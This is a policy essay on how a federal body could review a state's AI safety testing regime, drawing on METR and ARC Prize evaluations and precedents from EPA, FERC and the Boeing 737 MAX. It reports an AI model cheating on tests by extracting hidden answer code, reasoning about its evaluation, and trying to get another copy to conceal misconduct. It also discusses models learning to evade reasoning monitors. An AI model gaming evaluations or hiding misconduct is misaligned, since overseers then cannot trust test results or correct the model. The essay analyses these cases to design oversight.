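Suppose State A received initial approval after its legislature gave the office power to test models and halt releases. Two years later, the office reports that it has tested 48 releases and found 40 problems. Developers corrected 16 of the problems, or 40%, by the office's deadlines.

The reviewer can infer that the office finds problems, sets deadlines and records results even when they reflect badly on it. The reviewer can also conclude that developers often miss the deadlines, and should ask what the office did in each of the 24 cases. If it usually granted more time and imposed no penalty, its powers are having little effect on developers.

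The 40% rate of timely correction does not show whether developers fixed the serious problems on time. Suppose ten of the 40 problems were serious, such as a model that gave usable help with making a biological weapon. The 16 timely corrections could include all ten or none of them, so the rate for serious problems could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The office should report separate rates for serious problems and the rest, and explain why it classified them as it did.

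The rate also doesn't show how late the other corrections were, or whether the public was exposed in the meantime. If the office held back each model until the developer had fixed it, a missed deadline delayed the developer's release and harmed no one else. If the models were already on sale, people were using them with known faults. The office sets the deadlines itself, so it could raise the rate to 80% next year by doubling the time it allows.

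The figure of 40 problems has its own difficulty, because it leaves out those the office missed. Reviewers can estimate these by retesting a sample. Suppose they test the original versions of six releases, chosen at random, without seeing the office's results. They find eight problems, of which the office had found four. This suggests that the office finds about half of the problems present:

Estimated problems in all 48 releases = 40 ÷ (4 ÷ 8) = 80

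Developers would then have corrected 16 of 80 on time, or 20%. The estimate is very rough because the sample contains only eight problems. It is probably also too favourable to the office, because some dangerous capabilities are so hard to find that both teams will miss them.

The reviewer cannot infer that State A's regime has made AI safer or less safe, because nobody knows what the six developers would have done without it. If the office later finds fewer problems, developers might be building safer models, or the testers might be getting worse at finding faults. Repeating the retest each year would help to distinguish these, because the share of problems that the office finds would fall if its testers were getting worse.

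On this evidence, the approval body should leave State A at the initial stage and keep federal testers working alongside the state's. It should ask for the history of all 24 late corrections, starting with the serious ones. If the office knew of a serious problem and let a developer release the model anyway, without issuing an order or recording a reason, that case should outweigh 20 late corrections of minor faults.

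## How risk is measured

State A's figure of 40 problems in 48 releases depends on what its office counts as a problem. Another office could give the same models harder tasks, or mark their answers differently, and report 20 problems or 80. Choices like these make up an office's methodology, which has four parts:

- Tests: the tasks the office sets, the version of the model it uses, the tools and attempts it allows, and how it scores the answers.
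- Thresholds: the results at which the office requires more safeguards or halts a release.
- Treatment of uncertainty: what the office does when a test gives a wide range of possible results, or no usable result.
- Rules for updating: who can change the tests and thresholds, on what evidence, and how quickly.

The argument for reviewing State A's methodology, and not only its law, staff and enforcement record, is that the same model can pass or fail depending on the method. Other governments, companies and the public rely on the result, mostly without knowing how the office reached it. An approval body that doesn't examine the method may therefore vouch for tests that no dangerous model would fail.

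### One model, three estimates

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June that it had no robust measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to find a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model completes it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR sets more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day, and records how consistently the model finishes each one.

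METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, either by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

Suppose State A forbids the release of any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more until the developer adds safeguards. The last three columns show the office's verdict if it uses the estimate, the top of the confidence interval, or the bottom.

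| Cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | By estimate | By top | By bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail | Fail | Unknown |

An office that uses the top of the interval restricts a model unless the evidence shows it is below the threshold, while one that uses the bottom allows the release unless the evidence shows the model is above it. Two offices could therefore agree to discard the cheating attempts and still reach opposite decisions on GPT-5.6 Sol.

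None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense because the model didn't do the work. But a model that cheats might have been able to finish the task honestly, so this estimate may be too low. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. These last two rules give higher estimates, which also extend far beyond the longest tasks in the set.

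METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than choosing a number. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and therefore did not reach OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. An office that had to apply a 40-hour rule mechanically could not reason this way. State A's method should specify what happens when a measurement fails, for example that the release waits until a different kind of test gives a usable result.

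### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can affect a test result as much as the scoring does. This software, called a harness, connects the model to the test and controls what the model can see and remember between moves. In September 2026 the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions.

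ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, since at the maximum setting the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

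ARC Prize publishes both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, which allows a fair comparison. The Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety office should care more about the Provider Adapter result, because somebody who wants to misuse a model will use those features too.

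Both examples are unusually favourable to the argument for review. METR was working at the limit of its task set, and ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at puzzles, for which nobody has set a danger threshold. If the threshold had been ten hours instead of 40, all three of METR's estimates would have led to the same verdict. The choice of method matters most for models near a threshold, but an office's decision also matters most for those models.

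### Relying on a result without its method

ARC Prize labelled its two scores clearly, but a widely shared comparison left the labels out. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% was compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning this difference.

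If specialist journalists can miss the difference, a hospital that reads "approved by State A" is unlikely to ask which harness the office used. Other states and the federal government might not ask either, particularly if approval was meant to let them stop checking.

An approval body should require State A to publish its methods where it can, so that anybody who relies on a result can judge it. But publication alone is not enough. Some tests have to stay secret, either because developers would train their models on the questions or because the questions describe how to make weapons. And few of the people who rely on a result have the time or skill to assess a published method.

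METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a developer can have some control over what an evaluator publishes. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An approval body should find out whether developers have a similar veto over State A's results.

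### How a review could do harm

The approval body should not necessarily control how risk is measured, even if the method matters and outsiders rely on it. A review could make the methods worse in three ways.

The most obvious problem is delay. EPA, which has published rules on air-quality modelling since 1978, proposed its latest revision in October 2023 and issued it 13 months later as *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024). The revision took effect on 21 March 2025, according to EPA, about eight years after the previous one. ALL4 (2023), a consultancy that commented on the proposal, listed a lack of progress in advancing EPA's main model among the issues to address.

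AI tests go out of date much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's Standard harness in July 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. If State A had to wait 17 months for permission to replace a test, it would spend most of that time using one that was too easy for its developers' models.

Reviewers may also know less than the people they review. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a weakness in the test that the testers had not corrected. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

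OpenAI wanted a higher score, but on a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer gains from a test harness that makes its model look weak and has no commercial reason to point out the fault. Developers' expertise is useful to an approval body mainly when they argue against their own interest. The state's testers have less stake in the result, which is a reason to listen to them even if the federal reviewers disagree.

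The third danger is that if every state must use the same method, they all inherit its errors. Suppose three states test every model, and each state's method misses a certain dangerous capability 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three must use the same method and it fails in the same way everywhere, the chance is 20%. Real methods share many weaknesses, so the benefit of using different ones is smaller than this, and it disappears if a state that finds a problem doesn't tell the others.

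Using different methods also makes a safe model more likely to fail somewhere. If each method wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, the model has a 27% chance of failing in at least one of the three states. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for AI rules in general. New rules can improve on existing ones but complicate matters for companies, while copying existing rules keeps things simple but entrenches them.

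These objections are good reasons not to freeze or dictate a method, but much weaker reasons not to ask State A to explain how it chose its method and show that the method works.

### Four degrees of control

Existing schemes give the approving authority very different amounts of control over technical methods.

| Scheme | Who proposes the method | When the authority accepts a different one |
|---|---|---|
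| Air-quality models | EPA | If it gives nearly the same results, performs better, or fills a gap |
| Pollution controls in *Alaska v. EPA* | The state | Unless EPA can show that the choice is unreasonable |
| Imported meat | The exporting country | If the country shows that it protects consumers as well |
| Electric reliability standards | An expert organisation | If the standard meets the legal test, with "due weight" for the organisation's expertise |

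Suppose State A counts cheating attempts as failures, while the federal office discards them. State A would measure GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours and let it through, while the federal office would measure it at 71 hours and stop it.

#### Prescribed models

Regulators have to predict, rather than measure, the pollution from a factory that has not been built. EPA's Guideline lists the computer models for these predictions. The regulations reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Demonstration of adequacy* (2025) require each state air plan to use the listed models to show that it will meet the national standards, unless EPA approves a substitute in writing. Companies seeking construction permits must also use the listed models, according to EPA's *Air Quality Dispersion Modeling*.

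Before EPA designates a model as preferred, outside scientists review it and EPA compares its predictions with measured pollution. The model also needs public code, documentation and test data. If no model clearly performs best, EPA may choose on grounds such as past use and public familiarity.

A state can use a different model if it shows that the model's results are within 2% of the preferred model's, if it shows that the model predicts measured pollution better in that application, or if EPA has no preferred model for the problem. In every case, EPA's regional office must get the agreement of the Model Clearinghouse, a central group that keeps the regions' decisions consistent.

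The preferred models are not especially accurate. EPA cites an estimate that the predicted maximum concentration for a given hour could be wrong by 50%, even on flat ground and with correct data. An error of 5 to 10 degrees in the wind direction can change a prediction by 20% to 70%. EPA prescribes models anyway because it wants regulators to treat similar factories alike.

Under such a system, State A would have to prove that its own scoring rule predicts better before using it, because 11.3 hours is not within 2% of 71. EPA can test an air pollution prediction by putting a monitor downwind of a factory and comparing the reading with the prediction. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so neither State A nor the federal office could show that its number was more accurate. Without that check, prescribing a rule is hard to justify, except on matters such as the definition of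 cheating, where consistency is valuable in itself.

#### Review for reasonableness

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) concerned a diesel generator at a zinc mine. The Clean Air Act required the "best available control technology", which the state selects case by case, taking costs into account. In May 1999, Alaska's environmental agency found that a technology that cuts nitrogen oxides by 90% was technically and economically feasible. By September it had rejected that technology as too expensive and chosen one that cuts them by 30%. But the agency conceded that it could not judge how the cost would affect the mine, whose owner had refused to supply financial data, and EPA blocked the construction.

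The Court upheld EPA by five votes to four. EPA claimed only that it could block an unreasonable choice of technology, not that it could choose the correct one. The majority accepted this and placed the burden of proof on EPA. According to Ballotpedia's *Alaska v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Justice Kennedy complained in dissent that EPA had overturned the state's decision "by administrative fiat" instead of going to court. The majority thought EPA had used the power sparingly, since only two other reported court decisions involved such orders.

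The dispute was about equipment, not risk measurement, but the same kind of review would suit State A's scoring rule. State A could defend the rule by pointing out that METR uses it as standard practice. But if the office had adopted the rule a week after a developer complained, with no new evidence, it would be in much the same position as Alaska.

EPA was using a power to intervene in this case, but the Court observed that where a statute requires EPA's approval, EPA may withhold it simply because it would have decided differently. State A's regime needs approval, so Congress would have to write the reasonableness limit into the law for it to apply.

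#### Equivalent procedures

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service decides which countries may export meat to the United States. An exporting country may use procedures that differ from American ones if it shows that they provide the level of protection the United States requires. World Trade Organization rules include the same principle. In 2011, for instance, the service accepted an Australian system in which company employees do some of the inspection work under government supervision. The service reviews documents, audits the foreign system on site and inspects shipments again when they arrive.

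Under this approach, State A could keep its scoring rule if it made up for the lower estimates, perhaps with a lower threshold. It would have to prove that the combination protects people as well as the federal method. Two countries that inspect meat differently can compare contamination in the finished product. The nearest substitute in AI is to run both methods on models with known dangerous capabilities and count how many models each method detects. But such models are scarce, and in a trial with 20 of them, a difference of one or two detections would mean little.

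#### Due weight

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards to keep the power grid running. It is the "electric reliability organization" under a 2005 law, and its standards become mandatory only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on a standard's content, but it may not defer to NERC on how the standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must send it back to NERC. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular subject, but NERC drafts the standard.

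FERC has not treated due weight as automatic approval. In its first large review, in 2007, it approved 83 of 107 proposed standards and directed NERC to modify 56 of those 83.

The limit on deference would be useful in AI. A federal body could give weight to State A's testers on how to design a test, but none on whether a threshold favours a developer headquartered there. The rest of the formula fits less well. NERC can draw on engineers from the whole electricity industry, whereas State A has four testers. The statute does not specify how much weight an organisation of that size is due, so reviewers would probably give it whatever weight supported the decision they preferred.

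### The EU's assessment of its code of practice

The European Union has already assessed something like an AI methodology, a code of practice that makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code in a process that the European Commission's AI Office organised, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission and a board of member-state representatives judged it adequate.

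The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, define their own risk tiers, decide which level of risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The Commission therefore approved rules for choosing tests and thresholds without approving any particular test or threshold. This makes the code less likely to go out of date. But two developers could both follow the code and treat cheating differently, so the AI Office still has to look at each developer's choices.

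The assessment has two weaknesses as a precedent for approving State A. The AI Office had organised the drafting, so the Commission was hardly a detached judge of the code. The assessors also compared the code with the Act's obligations before developers had any record of applying it, so they could tell whether the code covered the right subjects but not whether evaluations under it would find a dangerous capability.

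### Approving the process and re-running a sample

A federal body could approve how State A chooses, validates and revises its testing methods, and then re-run some of the tests itself, without dictating which tests the state uses.

For each choice of method, State A would record its reasons, the alternatives it rejected and any objections from developers. This record lets a reviewer catch an unexplained reversal like Alaska's without deciding which method is best.

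EPA's rules are a good starting point for validation. Where EPA has no preferred model, a state must use one that has passed scientific peer review, is theoretically suited to the problem, has the data it needs, follows an agreed protocol and is not inappropriately biased. For construction permits, the last condition means that the model should not tend to underestimate pollution. Likewise, State A's tests should not tend to underestimate danger. The office could run each new AI model in at least two harnesses, including the developer's own, and act on the most worrying result.

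The rules on revision should say what triggers a change. State A might have to replace a test once the best models score above 90%, or once the confidence interval becomes too wide to support a verdict. Since 2018, EPA has also tried out improvements to its main model before making them official. It releases experimental "alpha" options, which nobody may use for regulatory decisions, and more mature "beta" options, which a state may use with specific approval. State A could similarly run a new test beside the old one for ten releases and, if the new test proved better, start relying on it without asking the federal body each time.

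The re-runs would check whether the process works in practice. Each test takes eight person-weeks, so re-running six of the year's 24 releases would take one tester about a working year. Some re-runs should repeat State A's method exactly, to check that the office carried it out properly. Others should use a different harness or scoring rule. If the federal testers had only repeated the first row of METR's table, they would have got about 11.3 hours again and learned nothing about the effect of the scoring rule.

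A random sample can easily miss the errors. Suppose State A reached the wrong verdict on three of its 24 releases. The chance that none of the three is in a random sample of six is:

(18/24) × (17/23) × (16/22) ≈ 40%

Doubling the sample to 12 would reduce this to 11% but would cost twice as much. It would be cheaper to keep the sample at six, choose some because they came close to a threshold, where a change of method is most likely to change the verdict, and pick the rest at random so that the office can't predict them.

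#### What this would miss

Under the middle position, a re-run cannot detect an error that State A and the federal testers share. If neither has thought to test for a certain capability, the re-run will repeat the finding that the model is safe. Inviting testers from another country or a private laboratory would reduce this problem, though most of them read the same research and use similar tests.

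Some models may also behave differently during testing. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, but it worries more about a future model that seems to behave well because it has learned to evade monitoring. According to METR, a traditional pre-release test cannot rule that out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Repeating such a test would give the same false reassurance.

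The process also would not reveal that a threshold was set at the wrong level. State A could give careful reasons for a 40-hour threshold, have experts review them and measure every model accurately, even if models became dangerous at 20 hours. Federal reviewers could reject a threshold that had no reasoning behind it, but on present evidence they would struggle to prove that a well-argued one was too high.

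## Choices to leave to the applicant and the developer

After reviewing State A's law, staff, enforcement record and methods, a federal reviewer may still think the state could have designed its regime better, perhaps by giving the job to another agency or by licensing developers instead of auditing them. Unless a rule limits which of these opinions the reviewer may act on, the reviewer can make any of them a condition of approval.

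Legislators and officials in State A make policy choices. They decide which agency oversees developers, whether it relies on audits, licences, inspectors or lawsuits, which companies pay most of the cost, and whether to be stricter than the federal standard. Developers make engineering choices, such as how to train a model, which safeguards to add, and who inside the company can stop a release.

Reviewers should leave policy choices to State A's officials, who answer to its voters for them. Developers don't answer to voters, but they should choose their own safeguards because they know their models better than any official does. If federal reviewers told a developer which safeguard to use, they would also be doing the job of State A's office, which would then have less reason to do it.

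### How the Clean Air Act divides the choices

Once EPA has set its limits on outdoor air pollution, each state decides who must cut emissions, and by how much, to meet them. If a region has to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 1,000 tons a year, the state can require the whole cut from one power plant or spread it over ten factories.

A 1967 federal law let states largely choose their own air standards and deadlines, and by 1970 they had made little progress. The 1970 amendments took away those two choices but still let states decide how to meet the standards, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Train v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1975; reproduced on Justia). Congress has since changed the deadlines but kept this division.

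*Train* concerned exemptions. States had nine months to write their plans, and some factories could not yet meet the limits the plans had to include. Florida postponed its limits until the federal deadline, normally three years after EPA approved the plan. Georgia applied its limits at once but could grant a variance, an individual exemption, to a factory that couldn't comply. EPA encouraged Georgia's method because Florida's required nothing before the deadline from factories that could already cut their pollution. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that a factory should get relief only under a much stricter section of the Act, which allowed one-year postponements for factories whose operation was essential to national security or to public health or welfare.

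The Court accepted EPA's view that a variance was an ordinary change to the state's plan, provided the state would still meet the national standard on time. If a plan satisfied the Act, EPA had no authority to question the wisdom of its emission limits, and the state could adopt "whatever mix of emission limitations it deems best suited to its particular situation". EPA would review a change by measuring existing pollution, comparing it with the standard and working out the change's effect.

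#### Why EPA may not reject a plan as too costly

A year later the Court considered a plan that a company called impossible to meet. Union Electric ran three coal-fired power plants in the St. Louis area, and Missouri's approved plan limited their sulphur dioxide emissions. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the company claimed that low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, that no reliable equipment existed for removing the pollutant, and that the unsatisfactory equipment on sale would cost over $500 million. It asked a court to review EPA's approval of the plan.

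The justices unanimously ruled against the company. The Act said EPA "shall approve" a plan that met eight criteria, which included a deadline, air monitoring, and assurances of adequate personnel, funding and authority. None of the eight mentioned cost or feasibility, although other sections of the Act did. Congress had also rejected a House proposal to require clean air "within a reasonable time." It chose a three-year deadline for the health standards instead, to force companies to develop better equipment. The deadline would have lost its purpose if EPA could reject a plan because existing equipment wasn't good enough.

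Other power companies argued that a plan could be too strict, because the Act called for measures "as may be necessary" to meet the standards. The Court read those words as a minimum. Under the companies' reading, EPA would have had four months to check whether every state's plan was exactly as strict as the standards required. A state that wanted cleaner air would have had to run two sets of rules, one that EPA had approved and a stricter one of its own.

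EPA may therefore use evidence about cost and technology to reject a plan for being too slow, but not for being too demanding. A company that can't afford to comply has to ask the state for an exemption or a variance, and may be able to challenge a refusal in state court. EPA can also consider feasibility when it sets a violator's deadline for complying.

Justice Powell, joined by Chief Justice Burger, agreed that the Act required this result but doubted that Congress would have wanted it. He pointed out that shutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than the polluted air did.

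In 1975 a federal appeals court also limited states' freedom by letting EPA require continuous controls, such as scrubbers that clean chimney gases, wherever they were feasible. Environmental Law Reporter's *Kennecott Copper Corp. v. Train* (1976) explains that tall chimneys and temporary shutdowns could supplement such controls but not replace them. A tall chimney lowers the reading at a nearby monitor by spreading the same pollution over a wider area.

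### Whether the reasoning carries over to AI

The Court could leave so much to Missouri because EPA could measure the air in St. Louis. If the state had chosen badly, the readings would have stayed too high, whatever reasons its officials gave. Nobody can measure the risk from State A's six developers as directly. Tests measure what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who uses it and how well its safeguards hold. Also, a state can correct a bad air plan and clean the air a few years late, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out.

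Without a measure of risk, a federal AI reviewer can't show that licences protect people better than audits, and State A can't show the opposite. Because the reviewer is no better informed than the state, the lack of a measure doesn't justify federal control of the means. Such control would only impose one federal guess on every state.

The air scheme also depended less on measurement than *Train* might suggest. EPA approved plans before they had reduced any pollution, so it had to rely on predictions, for which it now prescribes computer models. The eight criteria required each state to show that it had the monitors, staff and legal powers to find out if the prediction was wrong. An AI statute could copy that requirement without an equivalent of a pollution limit. State A would choose its own means but would have to produce evidence of observable results, such as how many known dangerous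 capabilities its testers find and how quickly developers correct them.

*Union Electric*'s rule about cost carries over more easily because it doesn't depend on a measure of risk. If developers find State A's tests too expensive, they can complain to its legislature, which can weigh the expense against the danger. Federal reviewers have no better claim to make that judgment. A weakness of the rule is that State A's voters would not bear most of the cost. Even Union Electric, the company, served parts of Illinois, whose residents had no vote in Missouri, and nearly all of a frontier model's customers live outside any one state. If Congress wants to protect those customers, it should write a cost limit into the statute so that reviewers don't have to invent one.

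Powell's worry also applies to AI. If State A ordered a developer to withdraw a model that hospitals were using to watch for dangerous drug combinations, the order could hurt people. Reviewers could ask whether State A's law allows a temporary exemption, with a public record of the reasons, and let the state decide who gets one.

### Other reasons for restraint

Missouri's plan drew on local knowledge. Only one of the state's five air quality regions exceeded the health standard for sulphur dioxide, so the state concentrated its controls there. Local knowledge helps State A less, since its developers release the same models everywhere. But State A does know its own agencies and courts, which is a good reason to let it choose who enforces the law. A developer's knowledge is more valuable. Its engineers may know that a safeguard stops working whenever they update the model, though they also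 have a commercial reason to prefer the cheapest safeguard.

Leaving the choice of safeguards to the developer also keeps responsibility clear, because a developer cannot blame federal reviewers for a safeguard it chose itself. If reviewers prescribe a safeguard and it fails, the developer can say that it followed instructions, and State A can say that it had no part in the decision.

Experimentation is a good reason to leave choices to states only when their results can be compared. If State A audits developers and a neighbouring state licenses them, other states can learn which works better if both count the same things. Florida's and Georgia's air plans differed, but both states had to meet the same national standard, so anyone could compare their results. An approval body that wants experiments in AI should therefore let states choose their instruments but require them to keep comparable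 records.

Secrecy matters most when the reviewers are foreign. Trager and colleagues warn that an international organisation's staff could learn algorithms, data techniques and key training settings through their work or by accident. Thieves could also copy the organisation's records. The proposed International AI Organization would let home governments inspect their own companies, but this would not remove the danger, because a detailed technical standard can itself reveal how the best models work.

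A federal agency reviewing State A has less reason to stay away, since it can hire people with security clearances and punish leaks under the same country's law. In both federal and international reviews, someone should still check, and secrecy only affects who that should be. For example, a foreign assessor could confirm, without seeing a model's weights, that a country's testers have full access to them.

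### The Boeing 737 MAX

A reviewer's restraint can also go badly wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but its Organization Designation Authorization program lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of their own company's work on the agency's behalf.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Faulty readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

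Boeing carried out the safety assessments of MCAS. The FAA at first reserved the right to review the system itself, but late in the certification it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to an investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020).

#### What the inquiries found

The FAA did not know enough to judge what it was delegating. Boeing had failed to report the scope and possible safety effects of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The inspector general's second report found that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not single out MCAS. Gates (2021) explains in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the assessment Boeing submitted also left out its assumptions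 about how pilots would react.

FAA had meanwhile asked a panel of experts from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities to examine the certification. The panel concluded that FAA's poor awareness of MCAS and "limited involvement" kept it from properly assessing Boeing's certification work on the system. It also found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who were certifying the aircraft, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The evidence on pressure is mixed, though, because the inspector general had found signs of it among Boeing's deputies in the same period, but not in connection with the MAX.

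The panel thought the FAA had delegated too much. But according to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel also thought the amount of delegation does not by itself make flying less safe, as long as FAA oversight is adequate.

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, which blames regulatory capture and is harsher on FAA. Its most useful observation for an approval body is that both Boeing and FAA suggested the certification had complied with FAA's regulations. A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing and FAA had followed procedure might therefore have found no reason to stop the aircraft from flying.

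#### What changed in 2020

When FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it kept for itself the decisions on whether the design changes met the regulations, according to HSToday. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act did not end delegation, but it attached conditions:

- Manufacturers must tell FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command.
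- FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond, unless the task is routine.
- FAA must approve each employee whom the manufacturer chooses as a deputy.
- Manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work.

The first two conditions address what FAA did not know about MCAS. It is harder to tell whether the Act works. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the inspector general said it was unclear whether FAA's oversight could catch future safety problems in Boeing's own certification unit. But the Act was then two months old, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) was still urging FAA to carry it out.

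### A test for leaving a choice alone

An approval body can leave a choice to the applicant or developer if someone else can check the results. Missouri chose its own emission limits, but EPA could check the results by measuring the air. Boeing, by contrast, both chose how MCAS would work and gave the final approval. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, comparing his inspectors to those of a lift company. He said a sign announcing that a lift had been inspected might be less convincing if the building's owner had done the inspection.

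The test needs some tightening. The FAA had the legal right to check MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but lacked the information that would have led it to look. So the person checking must have access, skill and enough information in practice. The check must also come before serious harm, or the two crashes that revealed the flaw in MCAS would count as a check. And it must measure the right thing. Otherwise a state could meet a local air-quality standard with taller chimneys, which spread pollution without reducing it.

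If a choice fails, the approval body should first ask for whatever is needed to check the results, such as access to a model or a record of the reasons for a decision. It should dictate the choice only if that would be impossible or take too long.

Most of State A's policy choices pass review easily. The state can choose which agency oversees developers, because federal reviewers can watch any agency's testers and read its files. It can also charge a small developer lower fees, because reviewers can check that the agency still has enough money. But exempting that developer from testing would fail review, because nobody outside the company would have checked its models.

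#### Yearly audits instead of licences

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until the office agrees. State A has chosen yearly audits instead. Its legislature added powers for the office to test a model before release and order a halt, but the developer can go ahead unless the office issues that order.

Federal testers could check the audits by retesting one release from each of the six developers and comparing the results with the auditors' reports. If the auditors had missed most of the serious problems, State A would have to do better, whether by auditing more often, hiring better auditors or switching to licences. The approval body should accept whichever of these worked.

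The choice causes problems when the office falls behind. After one of its four testers resigned, the office could test at most 17 of the year's 24 releases. The other seven would have to wait under licensing, but State A's system lets developers release them, so people could use an untested model for most of a year before an auditor looked at it. Those seven releases fail the test because the check comes too late.

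State A could fix this by requiring developers to have each release tested by someone outside the company first, without licensing every model. The rule matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

#### A developer's safeguards

Suppose three of State A's developers want to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. One trains its model to refuse such requests, another adds a separate program that screens the answers, and the third gives the full model only to customers it has vetted. State A's testers can try to get past each safeguard and count how often they succeed, so the office does not need to prescribe one of the three.

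If testers make 300 attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but real attackers learn from their failures. The testers should therefore include people who know how the safeguard works, and the office should repeat the test when the developer changes the safeguard. The testers should also write new questions each time, because a developer could otherwise pass by training its model to refuse only the questions it expected, leaving the risk from other questions in place.

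Other engineering choices are harder to leave to the developer. Suppose a developer monitors its model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct and penalises the model in training whenever they appear. The model might stop misbehaving, or it might learn to keep the signs out of its reasoning. In both cases, outside testers could find no signs of misconduct. State A should make developers disclose this kind of training and keep a copy of the model from before it, so that testers can compare that copy with the trained model. If a developer won't do so, the office has good reason to restrict the method.

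A developer can normally decide how to organise its staff. But if State A relies on some of those staff to do its checking, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, the office would need to know who sets their pay, who can dismiss them, and whether they can report a problem to the state without asking a manager.

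## Questions that belong to courts and other authorities

A federal reviewer will also face questions that are not for State A or its developers to answer. One developer might claim that State A's law violates the Constitution, and another might complain that the testing fees favour its larger rivals. Courts and antitrust officials already handle such complaints, and an approval body that tried to settle them first would duplicate that work and probably do it badly. But whether the regime protects anybody depends on the answers to some questions outside the body's remit, so it can't ignore them all.

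The body's discretion depends on whether the statute's list is closed or open. Under a closed list, the body must approve an applicant that meets the listed criteria and may not add its own. An open list names some matters and lets the body consider anything else that seems relevant. The wording usually indicates which kind it is. "Shall approve unless" suggests a closed list, while "including" or "in particular" suggests an open one.

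A closed list protects State A from new demands late in the review, and a court can easily check whether reviewers kept to it. But the legislature has to foresee every way a regime could fail. An open list lets reviewers respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but they could also refuse State A for reasons that have little to do with safety.

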